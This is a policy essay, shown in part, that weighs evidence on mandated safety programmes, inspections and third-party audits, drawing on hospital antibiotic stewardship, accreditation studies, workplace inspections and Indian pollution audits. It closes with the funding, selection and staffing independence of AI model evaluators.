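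A narrower requirement provides better evidence for premise 1. Srinivasan's *Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Updates* explains that in 2024 a Medicare programme began requiring eligible hospitals to submit data on antibiotic use and resistance to CDC's network, state that they were actively working towards doing so, or claim an exclusion. The share of hospitals meeting CDC's priority on tracking, which concerns the use of that network, rose from 60% in 2023 to 82% in 2024. The shares meeting the other five priorities each rose by no more than two points that year, and the share meeting the one on reporting was 34%, almost the same as in 2021. The tracking share was already rising quickly, from 43% in 2021, so the requirement cannot explain the whole increase. Still, hospitals seem to have responded most strongly where a rule specified exactly what they had to do.

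The evidence suggests that the mandates sped up a change already under way and brought in late adopters. Nobody has measured how much of the rise in adoption they caused, and a precise figure may be impossible to obtain because a federal campaign ran at the same time.

### On paper and in operation

A mandate can lead a hospital to set up a stewardship programme on paper, with a named leader, a policy and committee minutes, yet fail to get the programme running or change how doctors prescribe. Running the programme means that someone reviews prescriptions week after week and calls doctors about them.

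The core elements mostly capture the first. In 2014, 94% of hospitals already reported taking some action to improve prescribing, according to Neuhauser and McDonald, but only 60% reported leadership commitment and 62% reported education. By 2018 those two shares had reached 98% and 91%. Much of the rise in hospitals meeting all seven elements therefore came from the elements easiest to satisfy with a document. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that in O'Leary's study the share of programmes with a formal statement of support from the hospital's leaders rose from 53% in 2014 to 97% in 2020. Such a statement may help a pharmacist who has to challenge a senior surgeon, but it requires almost nothing from the hospital.

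In early 2020 Stenehjem and colleagues, several of whom worked for the Joint Commission, sent a 50-item questionnaire to 948 hospitals that had gained accreditation after a full survey in 2018, when the stewardship standard was already in force. An expert group had identified six practices that the best programmes should follow, and only 13.5% of the hospitals that replied followed all six. Most measured antibiotic use in days of therapy (80%) and gave doctors feedback in person or by telephone (72%), but only 37% checked whether doctors followed the hospital's own treatment guidelines. These figures may overstate how well hospitals in general perform, because only 30% replied and small hospitals, which tended to do worse, replied less often. The researchers adjusted for hospital size, but they could not adjust for how much each hospital cared about stewardship.

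Monitoring was also weak before the mandate. In *A Deeper Dive Into Antibiotic Stewardship Needs*, Vaughn, Petty and colleagues (2020) surveyed 46 Michigan hospitals in 2016 and identified monitoring compliance as one of four key needs. The 2017 standard did not require hospitals to check whether doctors followed the hospital's guidelines, and in early 2020 most of the accredited hospitals that responded to Stenehjem and colleagues were not checking. The 2023 version required this check.

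An AI developer's safety framework can fall short in the same way. A developer might publish its framework and run every evaluation on schedule without the results ever changing a decision about training or release. An auditor would need to trace specific decisions back to specific results, much as a hospital surveyor follows one patient through the wards.

### Antibiotic use and *C. difficile* after adoption

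There is good reason to think stewardship can work. CDC bases its guidance on published reviews of successful programmes, and it cites a Cochrane Library article whose title begins "Antimicrobial stewardship: we know it works". It is harder to show that prescribing improved once nearly every hospital had a programme. CIDRAP reported that O'Leary and her co-authors conceded there was not yet convincing national evidence that wider adoption of the core elements had improved antibiotic use.

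The largest before-and-after comparison since then found no overall change in the share of patients on antibiotics. Researchers from the CDC and state health departments reviewed the records of 13,653 randomly selected patients at 218 hospitals in ten states in 2023, and compared the results with a similar survey from 2015. CIDRAP's *1 in 2 US hospital patients received an antibiotic in 2023* reports that the share of surveyed hospitals with a stewardship programme rose from 79% to 99%. Yet in the 151 hospitals that took part in both surveys, 49.2% of patients were on antibiotics in 2015 and 49.1% in 2023.

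The researchers warned against reading this as proof that stewardship had failed. They argued that hospital patients now have more complex conditions, and that a lower rate of use does not by itself mean better use. New programmes could also have had only a small effect on the overall rate, because four in five hospitals already had one in 2015. If a new programme cut the number of patients on antibiotics by a tenth, a respectable result, starting programmes in the remaining fifth of hospitals would have lowered the overall rate by only about one percentage point, which a survey of this size could easily miss. But existing programmes were also supposed to be getting stronger over those eight years, and that should have lowered the rate further.

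The choice of drugs did change. The share of patients on fluoroquinolones, a class with serious side effects, fell from 9.2% to 2.8%. Stewardship probably contributed, but so did safety warnings from the Food and Drug Administration. The share on third- or fourth-generation cephalosporins rose by almost the same amount, from 12.3% to 18.6%, so doctors may largely have replaced one class of broad-spectrum drugs with another. In intensive care units for newborns, antibiotic use fell from 23.4% to 17.1%, continuing a roughly decade-long decline. The researchers linked such reductions to specific tools, including calculators that estimate a baby's risk of sepsis.

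Evidence on *C. difficile* is also mixed. Diamond reported on a study that found programmes unevenly effective against it, especially in smaller hospitals. HealthDay's *2015 to 2023 saw decline in health care associated infections* (2026) reported that the share of patients with any healthcare-acquired infection fell from 3.2% to 2.6% between the same two national surveys. That figure covers every type of infection, and hospitals were also improving hygiene and catheter care, so it is weak evidence about the effect of stewardship.

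A federal training scheme that began in 2017 had more encouraging results. It gave hospitals a toolkit for running a programme and teaching frontline staff to review their own prescribing. More than 400 hospitals took part, and both antibiotic use and hospital-onset *C. difficile* infections fell. *Association of a Safety Program for Improving Antibiotic Use* (2021) concluded that the scheme appeared to help varied hospitals set up programmes and teach clinicians to review their prescribing. The result is an association, and the hospitals that took part may have been readier to change than most. The 2017 standard did not require such training, since a hospital could satisfy its rule on staff education by handing out an antibiogram.

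## Whether inspected organisations get better results

The argument's second premise is that a safety programme improves results once an organisation adopts it and inspectors check it. Antibiotic stewardship is a poor test of this because almost every American hospital now has a programme, so researchers have few hospitals without one for comparison. Infection control, hospital accreditation and workplace safety inspections offer better tests, though researchers have often compared organisations that differed in much more than inspection.

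### How comparisons go wrong

The simplest method is to compare accredited hospitals with unaccredited ones. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* did this for heart attack patients in South Korea and found that those in accredited hospitals were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days. But accreditation takes money and management time, so hospitals with plenty of both are more likely to seek it, and their patients would probably do better even without it. This is *selection bias*, where the organisations that choose a scheme already differed from the rest before joining.

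Comparing each organisation with its own past can still make an ineffective scheme look effective. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) gave an example from a voluntary scheme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. A firm can join only if its injury rate is below its industry's average. Suppose that 100 firms with average rates adopt the scheme's methods, and that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members' injury rates will then be low and will have fallen since they adopted the methods.

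Other biases can make inspection look harmful. Inspectors often visit because of an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect tend to be more dangerous than average. Inspections also make firms keep better records, which can raise the number of injuries they report. After OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled. Better record-keeping probably explains much of that increase.

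Choosing which organisations to inspect by lottery avoids selection bias because the choice does not depend on how well a firm or hospital is run. Without a lottery, researchers can follow inspected organisations over time and compare them with similar uninspected ones. They can also use the date of a surprise visit, since the organisation does not choose it.

### What infection-control programmes achieved

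Inspecting a programme can do little good if the programme itself does not work. In the early 1970s CDC began the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) to find out whether infection-control programmes reduced nosocomial infections, those that patients catch in hospital. Researchers chose 338 American hospitals at random and reviewed the records of more than 339,000 patients. *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* (Haley, Culver and colleagues, 1985) examined how infection rates had changed between 1970 and 1975–76, allowing for other differences between the hospitals and their patients.

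The most effective programmes had four components: organised surveillance and control of infections, one infection-control nurse for every 250 beds, a trained physician, and a system for reporting wound infection rates to surgeons. Programmes with all four reduced infection rates by 32%. In hospitals without effective programmes, the overall rate rose by 18% from 1970 to 1976.

CDC's *Public Health Focus* calls SENIC the only controlled study of infection-control programmes. The study's main weakness is that hospitals chose for themselves whether to start one. The random sample of hospitals was representative, but those that had hired a nurse and a physician early may also have been keener to prevent infections in other ways. CDC also had a stake in the result. Dixon's *Control of Health-Care–Associated Infections, 1961–2011* explains that CDC undertook the study because it needed strong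 evidence to persuade more hospitals to adopt the programmes it recommended.

The Joint Commission made an infection-control programme a condition of accreditation in 1976. Dixon credits SENIC for this requirement, but the SENIC researchers were still reviewing records that year and published their main results in 1985, so the Commission could have had only early findings, if any. The 32% figure therefore reflects programmes that hospitals had mostly built without a mandate.

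A follow-up survey in 1983 came closer to testing premise 2, because by then surveyors had been checking for seven years. Hospitals had become much more active in surveillance and control, but CDC estimated from the features of their programmes that they could prevent only 9% of infections, compared with 6% in 1976. The country had about 2 million such infections a year, so hospitals could prevent roughly 60,000 more than in 1976, while about another 460,000 remained preventable.

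*Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) reports that more hospitals had programmes that worked against urinary infections, bloodstream infections and pneumonia, but the number with programmes that worked against surgical wound infections had not increased. Many hospitals still lacked enough nurses, a trained physician, or reports to surgeons. Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the CDC estimated that a programme paid for itself once it prevented about 6% of infections. Reports to surgeons in particular should have cost little, but surgeons may not have welcomed them.

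The requirement may have led hospitals to set up infection-control programmes without the components that made them effective. Similarly, hospitals later met the core elements of antibiotic stewardship far more often than the stricter priorities. If surveyors had insisted on all four components, hospitals might have prevented many more infections, but nobody tested this.

### Inspection compared with no inspection

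The best evidence that inspection itself improves safety comes from California. From 1996 to 2006 the state's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) compared 409 of the firms it picked with 409 similar firms it had not picked. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own logs, so that better record-keeping after an inspection would not distort the result.

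Injuries fell by 9.4% in the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no detectable harm to sales, employment or credit ratings. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

The study fell short of the randomised trial its title suggests because the researchers chose the comparison firms themselves, by industry, region and size. They knew which firms Cal/OSHA had picked but did not have the full list it picked from. Inspectors had some discretion, so some of the comparison firms may have been ones that Cal/OSHA selected but never visited. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate for this reason. But before the inspections, the two groups had similar injury levels and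 trends, so hidden differences between the firms probably do not explain the result.

The firms all had a single site and at least ten employees, and results could differ in larger organisations. The study also leaves out any improvements that uninspected firms made for fear of being inspected. If some of the comparison firms made such improvements, the true benefit of having inspectors is larger than 9.4%.

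*Randomized Regulation* describes a trial in Kenya in which researchers divided all 1,348 health facilities in three counties into 273 local markets and randomly chose the markets where government inspectors would enforce minimum patient safety standards. After each visit, the inspectors recommended closing the facility or set a timetable for improvement. Only 3% of facilities met the minimum standards before the trial, according to the World Bank's *A Global Model for Improved Patient Safety*. Inspection raised compliance in public and private facilities, with a larger increase in private ones. Higher compliance does not necessarily mean better health, and American hospitals start from a much higher level of compliance. Still, the trial is strong evidence that health facilities change their practices when inspectors who can recommend closure visit them.

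In both places the inspectors worked for the government, so neither result shows that a private accreditor, which depends on fees from the organisations it inspects, would have the same effect.

### Private accreditation compared with state inspection

The largest American study of accreditation and patient outcomes found that privately accredited hospitals had little advantage over those surveyed by states. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) covered 3,337 privately accredited hospitals and 1,063 under state survey. It used 2014 Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions of older patients for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. It compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for factors such as patients' other illnesses and hospital size.

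| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-surveyed hospitals | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 points (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 points (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.6) |
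| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 stars (−0.3 to −0.1) |

Only the difference in medical readmissions favoured accredited hospitals by a statistically significant margin. Lam and colleagues were making four main comparisons, any of which could show a difference by luck, so they decided in advance to accept a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 1.25% of the time. For medical deaths the figure was 3%, which would normally count as significant in a study with only one comparison. The difference in deaths is therefore better described as a small, uncertain advantage than as proof of no difference.

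Inspectors visited both groups of hospitals, so the study compares private accreditation with public inspection. It does not measure how patients fare in uninspected hospitals, and is therefore compatible with the finding that inspections in California reduced injuries.

In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini objected that the two groups were too different to compare. Of the state-surveyed hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. The Joint Commission's group included 216 major teaching hospitals, which treat the sickest patients. The billing records Lam and colleagues used do not show how ill a patient was on arrival, so if the accredited hospitals had sicker patients, the study would underestimate how well they did. The surgical results are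 especially weak because small hospitals rarely perform four of the six operations. Pellegrini argued that the comparison of surgical deaths depended almost entirely on hip surgery.

Lam and colleagues point out that selection bias works in the opposite direction, because hospitals with more resources are more likely to choose accreditation. An intensive care unit was present in 73% of the Joint Commission's hospitals, compared with 28% of the state-surveyed ones. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Comparing only hospitals with fewer than 100 beds would reduce both, and there were enough of them to do this, with 1,216 accredited and 987 state-surveyed.

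Pellegrini also used the study's figures to argue that accreditation matters. He calculated that the differences amount to 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions among more than 3 million patients. But this supports accreditation only if the groups are similar enough to compare, which he had denied.

The choice of accreditor made no significant difference either. The death rate among medical patients was 10.1% in hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and 10.3% in those accredited by its competitors.

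On this evidence, governments should not expect private inspectors to achieve better results for patients than their own would. They may have other reasons to use private inspectors. In AI, for instance, private auditors may have technical staff that a government lacks. Anyone who favours private auditors for that reason would need to show that they have this expertise, because the hospital evidence doesn't show that private inspection works better in general.

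### Closer compliance, and hospitals before and after accreditation

Researchers in Denmark compared hospitals that fully met accreditation standards with hospitals that met them only in part. They could avoid comparing hospitals that had chosen accreditation with those that had not, because the Danish programme covered every public hospital. Lam and colleagues report that, across 31 hospitals, patients in the fully compliant ones had lower death rates and shorter stays but were no less likely to need urgent readmission.

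This fits premise 2, but it doesn't remove selection bias. A well-managed hospital will probably be better both at satisfying surveyors and at keeping patients alive, even if the standards themselves save no one. In *Hospital accreditation*, the doctoral thesis behind these studies, Falstie-Jensen discloses that she had the idea while working for the Danish accreditor, which partly funded the research. She also says she began the work expecting to support accreditation, though she knew the evidence for it was limited.

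Denmark decided in 2015 to end the programme in its public hospitals, despite having some of the most favourable results. This is not strong evidence against accreditation, since a government may drop a scheme because of its cost or paperwork even if it helps patients.

Studies of hospitals before and after accreditation have produced conflicting results. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes within 30 days fell after hospitals gained accreditation in 2014. Staffing levels and patients' characteristics had not changed significantly. But the study compared the hospitals only with their own past, so better drugs or faster ambulances would have produced the same pattern.

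Researchers in Mexico tried to rule this out with a controlled analysis of trends over time. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and a possible rise in deaths, though one type of bloodstream infection became less common. The researchers suggested that accredited hospitals might have begun to receive sicker patients, but found this hard to reconcile with a rise in deaths from heart attacks. It is hard to see how accreditation could have caused those deaths, so the safest reading is that it brought no clear benefit in Mexico.

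Reviews of the whole literature look more favourable to accreditation than the best-controlled studies do. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. All the comparative studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality concerned either the Joint Commission or the Danish programme. The Joint Commission's own review, cited in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, classed 135 of 170 articles (79%) as favourable to accreditation or certification. But if most studies share a bias, counting them doesn't remove it. For example, if the accredited hospitals are richer than the others, more comparisons of the same kind won't show whether accreditation improved their results.

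In a newer review, *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for research on the Joint Commission's international arm. They included hospitals studied before and after accreditation but excluded articles that covered non-accredited hospitals. The review therefore lacks the comparison that could separate the effect of accreditation from general progress in medicine.

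### While the surveyors are in the building

Surprise surveys let researchers compare a hospital with itself a few weeks earlier and later, when its staff, equipment and finances are almost the same. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during the survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission surveyed between 2008 and 2012.

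Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That is about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted while surveyors were present. In major teaching hospitals the death rate fell further, from 6.41% to 5.93%.

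The interval comes close to zero, so the researchers checked whether ordinary variation between weeks could explain the result. They assigned random survey dates to the hospitals 1,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. The real fall was larger than 99.5% of the recalculated differences. Hospitals also admitted similar numbers and types of patients in both periods, which makes it unlikely that they turned away the sickest people during the survey.

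It is less clear what the staff did differently. According to Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), Jena, one of the researchers, called a survey "an enormous fire drill" for hospitals and had thought the distraction might harm patients. Yet the team found no significant change in *C. difficile* infections, deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital, or the other safety measures it examined. Staff may have washed their hands more often, checked on patients sooner or called senior doctors earlier, but this is speculation.

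Barnett and colleagues also found that the lower death rate ended with the survey. For a hospital surveyed every three years, an improvement lasting one week in about 156 would reduce its overall death rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The more important implication is that hospitals appear capable of safer care than they usually give, without new buildings or a new workforce.

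The comparison could not have detected a lasting benefit from accreditation, because all of these hospitals were accredited throughout the period and such a benefit would have lowered the death rate in every week. The estimated effect of surveyors' visits may also be too low, because hospitals that guessed when a visit was due could have become more careful in the weeks before.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed a single hospital for longer and found a similar pattern. The hospital's performance rose steeply before the survey, dropped immediately after it and then levelled off for three years. The hospital kept part of what it had gained from months of preparation, even though it could not keep up the effort.

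If hospitals temporarily improve their practices for announced surveys, unannounced surveys should find more problems. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested this in a Danish randomised trial, *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, which assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. They found no difference in how well the two groups met the standards. With only 23 hospitals, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The hospitals had also agreed to take part, so they knew a surprise visit was possible and could prepare for it.

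The Danish result only slightly weakens the case for CMS's strictness about an hour's notice. Australia nevertheless now requires short-notice assessments, for example with 48 hours' warning, in all its hospitals. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* sets out a plan to study whether this changes how staff approach safety between visits, which the Danish trial did not examine.

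The California inspections reduced injuries for at least five years, while the fall in hospital deaths lasted about a week. One likely reason is that many workplace hazards need fixing only once. A guard on a saw protects workers long after the inspector has left, but nurses have to watch for deteriorating patients every day. If that is right, premise 2 is most likely to hold where inspectors can demand a specific and lasting change, and least likely where safety depends on people staying alert.

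An audit may have a longer effect on some of an AI developer's practices than on others. A technical limit on who can copy a model's weights stays in place until someone removes it, so a yearly audit that prompts a developer to add one could do lasting good. How carefully staff read test results before a release depends on their attention that week, and they may read more carefully when an auditor is in the room.

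## Whether auditors report what they find

The argument's third premise is that auditors report the problems they find. The hospital evidence doesn't settle whether this is true, because surveyors who did not report serious problems may have overlooked them or kept quiet about them. An experiment with pollution auditors in India provides clearer evidence, because engineers remeasured the same pollution.

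### The parts of independence

An auditor can belong to a separate organisation and still depend on the client. Five questions show how much:

- *Who chooses the auditor?* A company that makes its own choice can look for a lenient one.
- *Who pays?* An auditor who lives on a client's fees has a reason to keep that client happy, especially if one client provides most of its income.
- *Who can dismiss the auditor?* Declining to invite an auditor back has much the same effect as dismissal.
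- *What else does the auditor sell?* Some hospital accreditors also sell consulting, which gives them a second income to protect.
- *Who checks the auditor's work?* If nobody does, an auditor risks little by skipping a measurement or softening a finding.

A hospital chooses and pays its accreditor, but the federal government checks some of the accreditor's surveys. In most audit markets, the audited party also chooses and pays the auditor, with similar or weaker checks. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly, so they created such a market.

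### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, because the state regulator's inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

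The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and it could close plants that filed no report and cut off their water and electricity.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 (roughly $480) per audit, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator was not following them up.

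Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and made four changes for them in 2009 and 2010:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept it.
2. *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a fund that the researchers had raised. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
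3. *Repeat measurements.* Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, at the same places in the plant and typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. *An accuracy bonus.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

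The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants without warning their auditors. This showed how auditors reported when they did not expect anyone to check.

Under the old system, auditors often reported made-up readings. For dust in chimney gases, they put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Repeat measurements showed only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit, compared with 7% above it in the auditors' reports. If plants had clustered just below the limit because they were complying as cheaply as possible, the repeat measurements would have shown the same cluster. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a narrow pass by default cost auditors less than taking a proper sample.

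The new rules removed most of the false passes. The table combines eight air and water pollutants, and its figures for the new rules are calculated from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| False passes (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

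Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. These firms already knew how to report accurately and did so when they had a reason to, so the reform did not succeed just by attracting more honest or more skilled firms. Some false reporting remained. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the dust limit, while repeat measurements put 14% there.

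### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

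The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, probably because an honest report was most likely to get them punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found it above ten times the limit. If nobody would act on an AI auditor's findings, accurate reports might not change a developer's behaviour either.

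### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the bonus each contributed. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked. With checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business from plants.

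When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new rules, relative to other plants. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after they discovered that someone was repeating their measurements there. Neither comparison was randomised, but together they suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered. The Gujarat results therefore don't show that auditors become honest just because clients stop paying them.

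The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineering colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second engineer can sample the same chimney. An AI evaluator could repeat another's test on the same checkpoint, but would find it harder to check a judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

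### Company accounts, breast implants and factories

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors periodically too, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not require it.

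There is some evidence that the inspections helped. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries whose governments refused inspections. All of them audited companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But it agrees with the evidence from Gujarat in suggesting that checks on auditors make them more willing to report bad news, even when the client pays them.

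An honest auditor can miss a fraud that it isn't required to look for. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under European law. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The EU has since made surprise visits to manufacturers compulsory.

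Koivula and Tlaie recommend the TÜV organisations, which grew out of steam-boiler inspection in the 1860s, as a model for AI. The PIP case suggests that anyone copying the model should also write down which records auditors must examine, even if they suspect nothing.

Who is on the audit team matters too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, was all male, or included someone who had audited the factory before. The teams weren't assigned at random, so some of these differences may reflect differences between the factories. The payment finding still fits the Gujarat result, and the training finding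 means that an auditor with no financial ties may still report too little because it doesn't recognise violations.

### Who pays AI evaluators

The evaluator METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Companies do give it what it describes as a significant amount of free use of their models. METR commits to disclosing in its reports any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

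METR can afford this because donors have been generous. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant of about $17 million. In 2026 METR secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* That is about $2 million for each of the roughly 35 employees it had shortly before. Its supporters include large American foundations, employees of the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

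Donors can also create dependence. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests models' abilities. Its *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The same funder had given it $8.5 million in April 2025. An organisation in that position would find it hard to publish something its main donor strongly disliked, although the donor is at least not the company under test.

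Some evaluators take developers' money. LMArena (2026), a company that ranks AI models by users' preferences, sells evaluation services to AI developers and other businesses, and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, with annualized sales of more than $30 million. LMArena does not audit safety, but a for-profit safety auditor could easily adopt the same business model.

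Research on credit ratings suggests that who pays auditors might affect what they report. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Evaluators can also have products to sell. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, on a website that also promotes Apollo's product, Watcher. If an evaluator sold a safety product to a developer and then assessed that developer's safeguards, it would be judging its own work. Andersen's consulting created the same risk.

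### Who chooses them and can send them away

An evaluator that refuses payment can still lose its role if the developer chooses someone else. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. OpenAI chose all four itself, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access to a developer's models and staff, and without that access it has little to report. In 2026 METR assessed the risks of AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced how it designed the exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option". This disclosure lets readers allow for that influence,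 but they cannot tell how a less dependent evaluator's report would have differed.

### People who move between evaluators and developers

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work at the companies that make them, so evaluators recruit there. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. She wrote in a forum post that METR has to compete with frontier developers for the people it needs. METR has advertised jobs paying up to $503,000 a year.

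Former employees may still own shares in the company they now assess. Koivula and Tlaie point out that staff usually cannot sell such shares until a set period has passed. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason not to embarrass it.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces these connections through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations it examines, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

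Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's own independence standard, AEF-1, has large gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company under test owns a stake in them, but he says the rules do not expressly stop a competitor from controlling them. He also argues that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

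These gaps would matter in any audit profession, and most look fixable. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but the connections alone do not prove that. He also dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a crank claim, so he disagrees with many evaluators about the danger as well as their independence.

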